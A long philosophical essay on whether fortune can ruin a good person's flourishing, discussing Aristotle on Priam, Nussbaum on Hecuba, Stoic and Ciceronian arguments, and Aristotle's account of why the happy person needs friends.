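Aristotle says that a person who has stopped flourishing because of great misfortunes will flourish again, if at all, only after a long and complete period in which they achieve many fine things. He does not explain why, but his definition suggests a reason. Flourishing consists in acting well, and it takes years to build up the friendships and work that give someone a full life to act in. Feeling satisfied again after a loss, which psychologists have measured, may happen much sooner, but it is not enough for flourishing. A woman who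 loses her family and her country at thirty may have raised other children and founded a school by seventy, but Priam was too old to have that much time left.

### Neither flourishing nor wretched

Aristotle says that a happy person "can never become miserable, although he won't become blessed either", if his luck turns out like Priam's. Scholars disagree about what this sentence means. The Greek words are *eudaimon* for happy or flourishing, *athlios* for miserable or wretched, and *makarios* for blessed.

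One interpretation separates flourishing, which is virtuous activity, from blessedness, which is virtuous activity together with the gifts of fortune. On this reading, Priam keeps his flourishing and loses only his blessedness. *Nussbaum on Aristotelian External Goods* (Soyo_Kim, 2025) reproduces part of Nussbaum's chapter on disaster, in which she attributes the reading to the commentators W. D. Ross and H. H. Joachim. She thinks its appeal comes from Kant, who held that fortune can add to or reduce a person's happiness but cannot affect their moral worth. The reading would make Aristotle more acceptable to anyone who thinks that what we praise in a life should not depend on events such as war.

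Nussbaum rejects the distinction between being *eudaimon* and being *makarios*, and holds that Priam loses flourishing itself. She points out that Aristotle introduces Priam as someone whom nobody calls *eudaimon*. When Aristotle sums up chapter 10, he also lists sufficient external goods as a condition of being *eudaimon*, separately from virtue. Nussbaum argues that he uses the two words interchangeably. In Book IX, for example, he asks whether the *eudaimon* person needs friends. He reports the opinion that people who are *makarios* do not, replies that it would be strange to make the *makarios* person solitary, and concludes that the *eudaimon* person needs friends. This argument would be confused if the words stood for different conditions.

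The lines around the disputed sentence support her too. Just before it, Aristotle says that no one who is *makarios* can become wretched, because he will never do hateful and base things. He then says the same of the *eudaimon*, as though he were repeating himself. Just after it, he says that many great misfortunes can move a person out of his happiness (*eudaimonia*). It is hard to see how Priam could be safe from losing flourishing when Aristotle goes straight on to describe how people lose it.

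In *Rational Self-Sufficiency and Greek Ethics*, a severe review of Nussbaum's book, White (1988) complains that she has more or less invented her opponents. He finds Joachim's interpretation Kantian "only in the most diluted way" and Ross's not Kantian at all. He may be right about both commentators, but that does not affect her argument from the text.

Brown's argument for distinguishing "blessedness" from "happiness" is harder to dismiss. In I.8, Aristotle argues from what spoils blessedness to what virtuous activity needs, and from there to what happiness needs. If the two words meant the same thing, the middle step would be unnecessary. Brown therefore takes blessedness to be the happy life as people ordinarily imagine it, in which everything one could wish for turns out as well as possible. Priam clearly loses that. But Brown also thinks misfortune can damage flourishing, because grief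 and lost opportunities reduce a person's capacity for virtuous activity. He and Nussbaum disagree about the meaning of "blessedness" and about whether external goods are part of flourishing, but on either view the fall of Troy damaged Priam's flourishing.

Aristotle also claims that a good man in Priam's position will never be wretched (*athlios*). This seems to conflict with chapter 9, where he says that Priam "ended wretchedly", using the adverb from the same word. But there he is reporting what everyone thinks, while in chapter 10 he is drawing a conclusion from his own theory, in which activities determine the character of a life. A wretched life in this strict sense is one of hateful and base actions, which a good man does not do, whatever happens to him. He can be in agony and still not be *athlios*. So if Priam was good, his life had stopped going well by the end but had not become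 the kind of life a wicked man leads.

### The good man on the wheel

Aristotle is much blunter in *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.13, where he returns to the subject while discussing pleasure. Some people held that a good man is happy even in great misfortune or while being tortured on the wheel, which translators often render as the rack. Aristotle replies that they are "talking nonsense", "whether they mean to or not". He argues that happiness is complete, and that nothing is complete if it is impeded. A man on the wheel can do almost nothing that he would choose to do.

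Someone might object that the man can do one very admirable thing: refuse to name his friends. But refusing only prevents something worse, so in Hirji's terms it is a conditional exercise of virtue rather than a complete one. Aristotle denies that the man is happy but does not call him wretched, so the passage is consistent with Aristotle's verdict on Priam.

The remark about the wheel also bears on a dispute about how much Aristotle cared about luck. White doubts that Aristotle was ever arguing against people who thought the good life invulnerable, and says Nussbaum offers no convincing evidence that he was. The remark is some evidence, since Aristotle evidently believed such people existed and were wrong. But he gives them one sentence in a chapter about something else, which is less than one would expect if refuting them had been a main purpose of the *Ethics*.

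Aristotle adds there that too much good fortune can also be an impediment. Perhaps we should then stop calling it good fortune, he says, because happiness sets the limit on how much is good. For example, a man might inherit so many estates that he spends his life in lawsuits over them. Jimenez emphasises that Aristotle also thinks wealth and power often harm people who lack the character to use them, much as a healthy person's food can harm an invalid. Getting what one wanted can therefore be bad luck.

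### Losing the means and losing the object

Nussbaum classifies the ways circumstances can interfere with good activity. They may take away a means of acting well, or the object of the activity, which is the person or thing it is directed towards. Either loss may block the activity altogether or only make it harder. She does not claim that Aristotle draws these distinctions himself, but his examples include every kind of interference. The cases below illustrate her scheme.

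| What is lost | Activity blocked | Activity impeded |
|---|---|---|
| The means | A woman who feeds poor families at her own expense goes bankrupt and has nothing left to give. | A judge with a painful illness still hears cases, but fewer of them and with less patience. |
| The object | A man's closest friend dies, and he can no longer do anything with him or for him. | A man's wife has dementia. On good days she enjoys his company, but she has forgotten most of their life together. |

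The difference between means and object affects whether a loss can be repaired. If someone pays the bankrupt woman's debts, she can feed people again. Nobody can restore what the man whose friend has died has lost, since a friendship with someone new would be a different friendship. But not every lost object is irreplaceable. Nussbaum observes in her next chapter that generosity needs people to receive it, and moderation needs food, drink or sexual partners to be moderate about. If every poor family left the woman's town, she could be just as generous to strangers in the next town.

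Priam suffered losses of both kinds. Losing his wealth and power left him unable to rule or give, and losing his sons left him unable to be a father to them. Nussbaum says we pity him because he has lost his "sphere of activity", which she thinks goes deeper than losing a feeling of contentment. Her scheme assumes, however, that a person who can no longer act well still has the character to do so, and misfortune might damage that character too.

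### Whether luck can destroy character

Aristotle concludes that a good man never becomes wretched, because he never does hateful and base things. If enough bad luck could turn him into someone who does them, he could become wretched.

In I.10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle seems confident that no amount of suffering can spoil a virtuous man's conduct. The truly good man, he says, bears his luck nobly and stays "foursquare beyond reproach". But in III.12 he says that pain "unhinges a person and destroys the nature of him who undergoes it" (quoted in Shmoop's collection). He is explaining there why cowardice is less voluntary than self-indulgence, so he may mean only that pain overwhelms people for a time. Even so, the remark is hard to reconcile with his claim in I.10.

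Nussbaum's example of a character that luck destroys is Hecuba, Priam's widow, in Euripides' *Hecuba*, first performed in about 424 BC. Nussbaum's chapter *The betrayal of convention* describes the play's opening, in which the ghost of Hecuba's youngest son, Polydorus, appears as a royally dressed child who seems to float towards the audience. During the Trojan War, his parents had sent him with some gold to King Polymestor, a friend in Thrace, to keep him safe.

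In *Martha Nussbaum*, a television interview with Bill Moyers, Nussbaum tells the rest of the story. Hecuba has lost her husband, most of her children and her throne, and she is now a slave. She remains morally firm, and even says that good character is stable in adversity. Then she finds Polydorus's naked body on the beach. Polymestor has murdered him for the gold and thrown him into the sea unburied. She decides that nothing can be trusted, and from then on she lives for revenge. She and the other captive women kill Polymestor's two young sons and put out his eyes. He prophesies that she will turn into a dog, but Nussbaum thinks she has already become less than human.

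Nussbaum argues that Hecuba breaks because she was good. Being good involves trusting other people, and Hecuba had built her moral life on such trust. When her most trusted friend turned out to be a murderer, she could no longer rely on anyone, and she could not live decently without relying on someone. A more suspicious woman would have had less to lose. Nussbaum says a good person is more like a plant, which needs support from its surroundings, than like a jewel. She grants that a collapse like Hecuba's is rare and takes extreme circumstances.

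The *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* review of *The Fragility of Goodness* calls Nussbaum's Aristotelian reading of the play "open to objection on various levels", and refers readers to a review by Malcolm Heath that deals mostly with *Hecuba*. *The Body's Cry for Justice in the Hecuba* (2009) relates the play to atrocities early in the Peloponnesian War, and takes its main question to be how a just voice can prevail in wartime over self-interest and deceit. That question bears on the revenge, because Hecuba first begs Agamemnon, the Greek commander, to punish the murderer, and he refuses because he is afraid of what his army will think. Acting for herself after that refusal does not obviously show that she has lost her character. The killing of the two boys, who had done nothing, is the hardest part to defend. Whatever Polymestor deserved, it looks like the kind of hateful act that Aristotle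 says a good person will never commit.

First Things' *Eros and Rage* points out that if Nussbaum is right about Hecuba, the example is a problem for Aristotle as well as for Plato. Nussbaum's thesis about flourishing does not need the example, but Aristotle's claim that a good person never becomes wretched is more vulnerable to it. He could reply that Hecuba was not *truly* good, because a truly good person would not have broken. No example could refute this, because he could say it about anyone who broke. But it would make the stability of virtue much less reassuring, since people could not know whether their own virtue was stable until something terrible had tested it.

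Some people do seem to withstand severe misfortune. Moyers raised the example of Viktor Frankl with Nussbaum. Frankl survived the Nazi camps and held that he was responsible for his attitude to his circumstances, though not for the circumstances themselves. Nussbaum replied that being able to separate the two is "a very fortunate thing". On her view, then, even a character as steady as Frankl's depends partly on luck.

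## The case for a good life that luck cannot touch

Socrates and the Stoics knew that luck can take away a person's money, health and children, but they denied that such losses can ruin a good person's life. The Stoics went further and denied that the losses make it any worse. A Stoic would hold that Priam, if he was a good man, flourished on the last night of Troy as fully as he ever had. The Stoics admitted that this sounds paradoxical, but thought it followed from premises that people have good reason to accept.

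### Wisdom and what it uses

In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Socrates asks a boy named Cleinias which good things people need to do well. They list wealth, health, good looks, good birth, power and honour, then several virtues, and Socrates adds good luck. He then argues that wisdom already supplies good luck, since sailors have better luck with a skilled pilot and patients with a skilled doctor. The argument is unconvincing because even skilled pilots sometimes drown.

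Socrates' next argument is better. A carpenter gets nothing from tools and timber that he never uses, and if he uses them badly he is worse off than if he had left them alone. The same goes for money and strength. A fool with a fortune can make more and bigger mistakes than a poor one, so he would be better off poor. Socrates concludes that wealth, health and the rest are neither good nor bad in themselves. In his view, only wisdom is good in itself, because it makes people use other things well, and only ignorance is bad.

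In *Tusculan Disputations*, the Roman statesman Cicero retells a scene from another of Plato's dialogues, the *Gorgias*, in which someone asks Socrates whether King Archelaus of Macedon is happy. Socrates says he cannot tell, because he has never talked to him. He gives the same answer about the king of Persia, since he does not know how educated or how good that king is. Croesus had shown Solon his treasuries as evidence of his happiness, but Socrates would not have accepted them as evidence.

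But Socrates also tells Cleinias that wealth and health, when guided by wisdom, are greater goods than their opposites, which suggests that a wise person who falls ill has lost something. In *Compassion*, a chapter on the long philosophical dispute about pity, Nussbaum follows the scholar Gregory Vlastos in thinking that, for Socrates, misfortune can affect how much a good person flourishes, though not whether they do. The Stoics denied that it can affect either.

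### The ascent to Beauty

For many people, losing someone they love would be worse than losing their money. Plato's *Symposium* offers a way to avoid this risk too. Socrates reports what a priestess, Diotima, taught him about how a person should learn to love. The lover begins with one beautiful body, then notices that other bodies are beautiful in much the same way, so obsession with one seems foolish. He comes to value beautiful souls above bodies, then the beauty of laws and ways of life, then that of the sciences. Finally he sees Beauty itself, which never began, will never end and looks the same to everyone who sees it.

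*Comments on some of the work of Martha C. Nussbaum*, a critique, quotes her explanation of why a life safe from luck appeals to people. An ordinary lover may never meet the right person, or may meet and then lose them. But the philosopher has a "boundless sea" of beauty to contemplate, and if one beautiful thing disappears, "he will feel the loss of the droplet hardly at all". Vlastos saw a serious defect in a closely related feature of Plato's theory, its implication that we really love a person's beauty or virtue and not the person.

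The critic thinks Nussbaum makes Diotima's lover sound merely prudent, when he also wants to give birth to true virtue, partly as a substitute for living forever. The critic adds that the ascent is risky, since few people will complete it and Beauty itself may not exist. Someone who gives up human loves and never reaches the top may have lost a great deal. But Plato's promise concerns those who reach it, and what they love cannot die or leave them. Plato applies a similar idea to ordinary life in the *Republic*, in a passage Nussbaum quotes in *Compassion*. He says a good man needs other people less than anyone else does, so he finds it least terrible to lose a son, a brother or his money.

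### The Stoic argument

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC. Most of the early Stoics' writings are lost, and one of the fullest accounts of their ethics comes from Cicero, who was not a Stoic. In *De Finibus* (Loeb translation, 1931), he has Cato, a Roman senator who studied Stoicism, make the Stoic case. The argument below combines Cato's version with one recorded by Diogenes Laertius, a later biographer of the philosophers.

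1. A good thing always benefits whoever has it, just as heat always warms.
2. Wealth, health and other external goods harm people who use them badly.
3. So external goods are not really good.
4. Virtue always benefits, because nobody can use it badly. It is therefore the only good, and vice is the only evil.
5. People flourish if they have what is good and are free from what is bad.
6. Luck cannot give people virtue or take it away.
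7. So luck cannot make people flourish or stop them from flourishing.

The Stoics called everything other than virtue and vice "indifferent", but they thought it reasonable to choose some indifferent things over others. Health, sharp senses, freedom from pain, reputation and wealth are "preferred" indifferents, and their opposites are "dispreferred". Zeno's Greek term for the preferred ones means "promoted", and he explained it by saying that people at a royal court speak of promoting the officials below the king, but never the king himself. His follower Aristo held that all indifferent things are equal. Cato replies that wisdom would then have no use, since a wise person would have no reason to choose one thing over another.

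Cato holds that preferred things, such as health, have a different kind of value from virtue, so that wisdom and health together are worth no more than wisdom alone. He compares bodily advantages beside virtue to a lamp in sunlight, a drop of honey in the Aegean, and an extra sixpence for Croesus. These comparisons do not quite fit his claim, because the sixpence does make Croesus slightly richer. His example of a shoe is better. If the merit of a shoe is to fit the foot, a bigger shoe has no more of that merit, and neither do ten pairs. Cato thinks happiness is likewise no more desirable for lasting longer. A wise man therefore need not follow Solon's advice to wait until his last day to judge whether he has been happy. At the end of Book III of *De Finibus*, Cato remarks that if Croesus had ever been happy, he would still have been happy on the pyre that his conqueror, Cyrus, built for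 him.

The weakest step in the argument is from the fact that people can misuse health to the conclusion that health is not good. Good health makes a burglar more dangerous, but it may still benefit a woman who uses hers to run a school. Health may be good provided that a person uses it well, much as Roche counts external goods as part of flourishing only when virtue accompanies them. Since wise people always use health well, it would always be good for them, and illness would deprive them of something good.

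Other versions of the argument have the same gap. In the *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero imagines a man who is healthy, strong, rich and powerful but also unjust, cowardly and stupid. Cicero infers from the man's misery that health and riches are not goods, but the example shows only that they are not enough for happiness. He also asks where the list of goods would end, since anyone who counts health may have to count white teeth and handsome eyes. An Aristotelian can agree that white teeth are a very small good. Cato argues that whatever is good is praiseworthy, and whatever is praiseworthy is morally honourable. Good eyesight is a counterexample, since it is good but nobody deserves praise for it.

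A Stoic has a better reply, which is that wise people can use even illness well, by being patient and considerate while they are ill. If the good lies in how people use things, it should not matter which things they have. Hirji's example of a shoemaker who has only scraps of leather is a problem for this reply, because she cannot make excellent shoes from them however skilled she is. So the Stoic has to deny that living well is like making something.

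### The archer

Cato's most famous illustration, in *De Finibus*, is a man aiming a spear or an arrow at a target. The man is trying to hit the target, but Cato says his ultimate end is to do all he can to aim straight. Hitting the target is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". If a gust of wind blows the arrow off course after it leaves the bow, he has still shot just as well. Similarly, a father who does all he can for a sick daughter has acted as well as anyone could, whether or not she recovers.

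Cato goes on to compare wisdom to dancing rather than to medicine or navigation. A navigator works to reach a port, whereas a dancer's aim is the dancing itself. This lets a Stoic answer a question that Hirji leaves open, about the soldier who holds his position all day while someone else opens the city gates. The Stoic can say that the soldier did everything courage requires, and that the betrayal does not make what he did less courageous. Most people would agree that the soldier should not be thought less of.

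But archery is a skill worth having only because people have reasons to hit targets. The later Stoic Epictetus, a former slave, answered that ball players try hard to catch the ball, though none of them thinks the ball itself is good or bad. He is right that people can strive wholeheartedly for something that has no worth of its own, but dropping a ball hurts nobody, which is part of why people can enjoy the game. The father at the bedside wants his daughter to live far more than he wants to have nursed her well, and his nursing is admirable because her life is worth saving.

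The example of the archer is therefore a good reason not to judge people by results they could not control, but it does not show that those results make no difference to how well their lives have gone.

### Cicero's dilemma

The Stoics' opponents also had trouble making their views consistent. Aristotle's later followers, the Peripatetics, held that misfortunes such as poverty and exile are really bad. They also held, at least as Cicero reports them, that a wise person is always happy. Cicero argues in *De Finibus* V and *Tusculan Disputations* V that they must give up one claim or the other:

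- If misfortunes are really bad, a wise person may suffer so many that he is no longer happy.
- If no number of misfortunes can make a wise person unhappy, they are not really bad.

Cicero imagines a wise man who is blind, infirm, gravely ill, exiled, childless, destitute and on the rack. Zeno would call this man supremely happy. Cicero says that no jury of ordinary people would believe this, but that the learned would at least find it consistent.

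Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, accepted that misfortune can make a wise person unhappy. Cicero reports that in a book on the happy life Theophrastus counted torture, exile, the loss of children and the ruin of one's country as great causes of misery. He also praised the verse "Fortune, not wisdom, rules the life of man." Other philosophers condemned him for it, and a speaker in *De Finibus* calls his view unmanly. Cicero thinks Theophrastus reasoned correctly from his premises. If so many goods depend on the body and on chance, it is reasonable to conclude that fortune has more power over a life than good judgement.

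Antiochus, who had taught Cicero in Athens, held that virtue is enough for a happy life, but that the happiest life also needs bodily and external goods. In *De Finibus* V, Cicero's friend Piso defends this compromise by pointing out that people describe a thing by its largest part. They still call a corn crop heavy if it has a few wild oats in it, and Marcus Crassus kept his nickname, "the unsmiling", although he had laughed once in his life. Piso says virtue would outweigh the earth and the sea together, so a virtuous life counts as happy even if it lacks some other goods.

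Piso's main example compares two Romans, Quintus Metellus and Regulus. Metellus held the highest offices, saw three of his sons become consuls, and left four living sons and three married daughters. Regulus died of hunger and lack of sleep as an enemy's captive. Piso says that if both were wise, both were happy, but Metellus was happier. The Stoics must say that Metellus was no happier, although they admit that his life is the one to select. Piso thinks they have merely renamed other people's ideas, as thieves change the marks on stolen goods. The sceptic Carneades had also said that the dispute was only about words. Cato denies this, arguing that a Stoic, unlike a Peripatetic, can call a man on the rack happy.

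Cicero replies that nobody can be happier than happy, because a person who lacks anything is not yet happy. But this depends on his definition of happiness as having good with no evil mixed in. Few people use the word so strictly, and a marriage can be happy despite some bad months. Antiochus does not contradict himself, then, but his view is still hard to believe. He accepts that pain and bereavement matter to happiness, yet holds that no amount of them could make a virtuous person unhappy. Piso's image of the scales shows how confident he is of this, but gives no reason to believe it.

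Aristotle himself avoids the dilemma, because in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he claims only that a good person never becomes wretched, not that a wise person is always happy. This position is closer to Theophrastus's than to Antiochus's. Cicero does not seem to have noticed, since he has Piso contrast Theophrastus with Aristotle and suggest that Aristotle's son may have written the *Ethics*.

If Aristotle is right, virtue does not guarantee happiness. Cato says he would not value virtue much if the wise could be miserable, and Cicero fears that if virtue is subject to fortune, people would do better to pray than to rely on it. These are reasons to hope that the Stoics are right, but they don't show that they are. Cicero also argues that people who can lose what makes them happy will be afraid of losing it, and that nobody who is afraid is happy. He tells of a Spartan who heard a merchant boast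 about his ships and replied that a fortune which depended on ropes was not very desirable. Cicero is partly right, since dread can spoil a life in which nothing has yet gone wrong. But many people love their children without spending their days in terror, and even if believing the Stoics made people calmer, that would not make the belief true.

### Grief for a child

Cicero had recent reason to doubt the view he defends in *Tusculan Disputations*, that virtue is enough for happiness. His daughter Tullia had died in childbirth, and according to an introduction to the work, he gave up public business, withdrew to a country house and wrote it there. In the fifth book, he admits that when he thinks about his own troubles, he begins to distrust this view. He then reproaches himself for judging the power of virtue by his own weakness.

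The Stoics thought that emotions are judgements. A grieving father believes that something terrible has happened to him, and in their view he is wrong. The emperor Marcus Aurelius, one of the gentler Stoics, recommended comforting people who lament their fortune as one would comfort a child who has lost a toy. In *Compassion*, Nussbaum links this attitude to the Stoic belief that all human beings have equal worth. On the Stoic view, parents should give most of their care to their own children because that is their assigned role, not because those children matter more than others. She also points out that equal concern does not require indifference, since a person could believe both that every child matters equally and that every child's death is a disaster.

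Brown calls it lazy to object that nobody could live as the Stoics recommend, since a single Stoically minded person would be a counterexample, and Stoics can admit that their ideal is out of reach until society changes. He is also wary of appealing to what most people believe, because Aristotle drew his common opinions from one small culture, and the Stoics think most people are deeply mistaken about what is good.

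If virtue requires valuing things correctly, as Brown argues, a father who thinks of his daughter's survival as merely preferable has misjudged what she is worth. The Stoics agree that virtue requires this, but they explain differently how people learn to do it. Infants seek food and safety long before they have any idea of the good. As they mature, the best of them come to care more about the harmony of their choices than about the things they first wanted. Cato compares this to growing fonder of a new friend than of the person who introduced you.

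Brown's appeal to human nature may be too generous to the Stoics. Such evidence could show that parents cannot help grieving, but a Stoic could treat the grief as a persistent illusion, like the bent look of a stick in water. Considering what the death meant for the daughter is more useful. The Stoics hold that nothing except vice is bad for anyone, so they have to say that her death was not bad for her either, and that her father has nothing to grieve over on her behalf. Many people who could admire a father for bearing his own loss calmly would not accept that his daughter had lost nothing good.

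### Why relieve what is not bad?

The same difficulty arises with strangers, because it is hard to see why anyone should relieve hunger and illness if they are not bad for people. The Stoics thought compassion was a mistake for the same reason that grief was, but they still thought people should help each other. Nussbaum, in *Compassion & terror*, discusses a letter in which the Roman Stoic Seneca tells masters not to beat their slaves or use them for sex. Seneca does not condemn slavery itself. When an imagined master says that a man is a slave, Seneca replies, "Will this do him any harm?" Nussbaum objects that a master could ask the same question about a beating.

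A Stoic could answer that a master who beats a slave harms himself by becoming unjust. Socrates thought the same about his accusers. But this does not explain why the beating is unjust if the slave loses nothing that matters. The theory of preferred indifferents helps, because the slave has good reason to prefer an unbroken arm, and justice may consist partly in respecting such preferences. Nussbaum doubts that mere preferences can support everything the Stoics based on them. Some Stoics risked their lives for political freedom, which is hard to justify if freedom makes no difference to how well anyone lives. The ancient Stoics could add that Zeus had arranged nature so that it was fitting to pursue health and safety, but a modern Stoic who does not believe in providence cannot.

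The Stoics also had criticisms of compassion, which Nussbaum sets out in *Compassion*. One is that it is unfair. Adam Smith, who took up the point, imagined a humane European who would lose a night's sleep if he were about to lose his little finger, but would snore soundly after an earthquake had killed a hundred million people in China. Another is that anyone who minds losses so much will come to hate the people who cause them, as Hecuba does. Seneca wanted the emperor Nero to care less about wealth, power and insults so that he would be less cruel. The Stoics also thought pity insulting, because it treats the sufferer as someone whose life misfortune can ruin.

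Nussbaum takes the point about dignity seriously but sees no need to choose between respect and compassion. People can admire how a woman bears the death of her children and also think something terrible has happened to her. If the deaths were not a serious loss, it is unclear what fortitude she would be showing. This reply is effective because the Stoics themselves admired fortitude. The unfairness of compassion is a reason to correct it, perhaps by learning to care more about people far away, but it has no bearing on whether an earthquake is bad for its victims.

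Immanuel Kant kept the Stoic view that misfortune cannot affect a person's moral worth, but he thought happiness depends partly on money, health and social position. Nussbaum notes that this dependence gives people strong reasons to help each other.

Lawrence Becker's *A New Stoicism* (1998) tries to keep the ancient Stoic conclusion without relying on providence. Becker replaces the rule "follow nature" with "follow the facts." He treats virtue as the perfection of agency, roughly the ability to shape all of one's projects into a coherent life in light of everything one knows. His ideal Stoic can have deep attachments and strong emotions, which makes the ideal much more appealing but also brings Becker closer to Aristotle. On this view, a Stoic father can love his daughter deeply and mourn her death, and he differs from an Aristotelian mainly in holding that her death has not made his life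 go worse.

Becker's version shows especially clearly how much the Stoics need the premise that luck cannot take virtue away, which they themselves disagreed about. Diogenes Laertius reports that Cleanthes, the second head of the school, thought nobody could lose virtue, while his successor Chrysippus thought drunkenness or melancholy could destroy it. Nussbaum argues in *Compassion* that hunger, illness and contempt can damage people's capacity for choice if they come early enough in life or last long enough. Brain injuries and dementia can do the same to adults who have lived well for decades. Most people who dread dementia dread it because it would happen to them, which counts against the reply a Stoic might give, that someone whose agency has gone is no longer there to be harmed.

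## Friendship, love and citizenship: goods that depend on other people

A Stoic would count friends among the things worth preferring, alongside health and a decent income. Aristotle calls them the greatest of external goods and devotes two of the ten books of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to friendship. His word *philia* is broader than "friendship" and covers the love between parents and children, the looser ties among fellow citizens, and the friendships people choose. In all of these, the good lies in the relation between people, so the other person is not a means to it in the way that money is a means to other things.

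In her chapter on relational goods, Nussbaum points out that contemplation needs objects, just as generosity needs people to give to. But objects of thought almost never run out, because people can think about absent things and about thought itself. Friendship needs one particular person who is alive, within reach and willing to remain a friend.

Nussbaum also thinks that good people run more of this risk than bad ones, because courage, political commitment and love of friends lead them into situations where they may die for acting well. In *Friendship and Tragedy*, published in First Things, the philosopher Charles Pinches observes that this claim depends on relational goods. Someone who valued only bodily comfort would also be exposed to luck, since he might develop chronic pain, but being a better person would not add to his risk.

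### When a friend moves away, falls ill or changes

Suppose Anna and Ruth taught at the same school for thirty years. They sit on the town council together, and most Sundays they walk and argue about what they have been reading. Then Ruth moves abroad to live near her daughter.

According to Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, distance interrupts the activity of a friendship but does not end the friendship, though a long absence seems to make people forget it. Aristotle is applying his distinction between having a virtue and using it. Since flourishing consists in activity, Anna has lost something by the first Sunday, although she and Ruth are still friends. How much she has lost is less clear. Aristotle says that friends want above all to live together, but for human beings he takes this to mean sharing discussion and thought, not feeding in the same place as cattle do. By that standard,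 a weekly telephone call would save much of the friendship, though not the walks or the council.

Suppose that Ruth stays but becomes seriously ill. On Aristotle's advice about friendship, Anna should go to her unasked, and Ruth should hesitate before asking Anna to share her troubles. Anna may be a better friend now than she has ever been. But nursing aims to relieve something bad, so in Hirji's terms it is a conditional exercise of kindness, and the two women can no longer do many of the things they did simply because they enjoyed them.

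In the last case Ruth is healthy and lives in the same street, but over several years she becomes corrupt, steering council contracts to her son-in-law and sneering when Anna objects. Aristotle says that one should help such a friend if she can still reform, and that rescuing her character matters more than rescuing her property. If Ruth cannot reform, Anna does nothing strange in giving her up, because she is no longer the person Anna befriended. Anna should still make some allowance for the old friendship, unless Ruth's wickedness is extreme. Aristotle thinks a friendship also ends when one friend improves greatly and the other does not, as when one of two childhood friends never grows up.

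A change of character can also cast doubt on the past. Anna may wonder whether Ruth was ever honest. Aristotle thinks that a person whose friend only pretended to love him for his character has more reason to complain than someone cheated with counterfeit money. But if Ruth was honest at forty, what she does at sixty does not undo their earlier friendship.

Aristotle's advice can seem cold. If Anna loved Ruth for her honesty and ends the friendship when Ruth becomes dishonest, she may seem to have loved honesty more than Ruth. Vlastos makes a similar complaint about Plato. The advice also doesn't suit families. Aristotle himself cites mothers as people who want someone to live, for that person's own sake, and few mothers would stop loving a daughter because she took bribes.

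### What a happy person needs friends for

In *Nicomachean Ethics* IX.9, Aristotle considers the opinion that happy people do not need friends because they already have everything good. According to a proverb of the time, people do not need friends when fortune is kind. Aristotle replies that people who say this are thinking of useful friends. He thinks a happy person does not need those, and has little need of people who are merely amusing, but does need friends who are good people.

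Several of Aristotle's reasons for thinking we need friends are instrumental. Friends help in bad times, company makes it easier to stay active, and good people train each other in virtue. Anna might have given up on a long history of Rome if Ruth had not been waiting to argue about it. But a nurse, a deadline or a strict teacher could provide some of these benefits. Aristotle adds that prosperous people need someone to benefit. The recipient is part of the act of giving, so this reason comes closer to showing that other people are part of a good life and not only a means to it. It does not show that they must be friends, although Aristotle thinks it nobler to benefit friends than strangers.

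Another argument is that friendship helps people know themselves. A happy person wants to contemplate actions that are both good and his own, but people can observe their neighbours better than themselves. A good friend is "another self", so the friend's actions are good and also, in a way, one's own. The *Magna Moralia* compares such a friend to a mirror, because people overlook in themselves faults they blame in others. Cooper argues from this that people need friends like themselves to know their own characters. Anna might notice that her friend Ruth interrupts people in meetings and realise that she does the same.

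Cooper recognises that people may be as blind to their friends' faults as to their own. The method is also somewhat circular, because Anna must already know something of her own character to know that Ruth resembles her. A blunt colleague who told Anna that she interrupts people might help her more.

Kim (2021), in *Aristotle’s Nicomachean Ethics ix 9 on Why the Happy Person Needs Friends*, defends a stronger version. Modern translators usually have Aristotle say that we can contemplate our neighbours *better than* ourselves, but Kim takes him to mean that we can contemplate them *rather than* ourselves. Anna can examine her own conduct for a few minutes before she tires, but Kim thinks that for Aristotle only sustained activity matters to happiness. She therefore needs friends and is not just better off with them. Kim concludes, against most commentators, that Aristotle's answer in this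 chapter is instrumental, because friends make one's own activity possible. This need not be selfish, since Aristotle values virtue both for itself and for its contribution to happiness, and could value friends in both ways too.

"Instrumental" may be the wrong word for this. A bus that takes a singer to the concert hall is a means to her duet, but the second singer is part of the duet. If Anna needs to think *with* Ruth about how they have lived, then Ruth is likewise part of what she needs, and Kim's view is closer than it sounds to the view that friends are constitutive of flourishing.

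Aristotle's longest argument points the same way. In outline it runs:

1. Life is good and pleasant for a good person, and human life consists chiefly in perceiving and thinking.
2. People who perceive or think are aware of doing so, and a good person enjoys this awareness of being alive.
3. A good person feels towards a friend as towards himself.
4. So the friend's existence is desirable to him in the same way as his own, or nearly so.
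5. He needs to be aware of the friend's existence too, which happens when they live together and share discussion and thought.
6. A happy person must have what is desirable for him, or he will lack something.
7. So a happy person needs good friends.

Walker (2010) emphasises that, in this argument, the friend's active life is worth choosing for its own sake, nearly as much as one's own, and not just for the help or self-knowledge it brings. But line 6 is too strong. It implies that every good person Anna has not befriended leaves her life deficient, yet in the next chapter Aristotle says that nobody can have many close friends. Line 3 also needs more support than the phrase "another self" can give it. Aristotle tries to provide that support in IX.4 by arguing that the marks of friendship, such as wishing someone well for their own sake and sharing their joys and griefs, are all found in a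 good person's attitude to himself. This shows that the two attitudes are similar, but not that Anna must value Ruth's life almost as much as her own.

### Every other good, but alone

Early in IX.9 Aristotle makes the simpler point that "no one would choose the whole world on condition of being alone". Book VIII opens with much the same claim. Scholars disagree about how much this point adds to the other arguments.

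Cooper thinks the appeal adds little. He grants that if someone could know himself and find his life worth living without friends, Aristotle would have given him no strong reason to make any. Nussbaum thinks the appeal settles the matter. In a passage Pinches quotes, she says that we regard a life without friends, even one with every other good, as "so seriously incomplete that it is not worth living". She concludes that friends are parts of flourishing and not merely means to it.

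What people would choose is good evidence of what they value, but it does not by itself show why they value it. They might refuse a solitary life only because they expect to be lonely and bored, and not because they value friends for their own sake. To separate these explanations, suppose that after Ruth moves away Anna could take a drug that removed her loneliness, and that a tutor or an AI companion could keep her reading and point out her faults. If Ruth had been only a means to these things, Anna would have lost nothing she could not replace. But most people would think she had still lost Ruth herself, whom nothing could replace. Cooper may well be right about what the argument from self-knowledge proves, but Nussbaum gives a better account of what friends mean to people.

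Nussbaum goes further by drawing on IX.4, where Aristotle says that nobody would choose to possess the whole world if he first had to become someone else. Aristotle adds that God already possesses the good, but this does not satisfy anyone's wish to have it. Nussbaum infers that wishing for a good life for oneself means wishing for a life in which one would still exist. If I am social by nature, she argues, the happy solitary would not be me, and I would be wishing for someone else to take my place.

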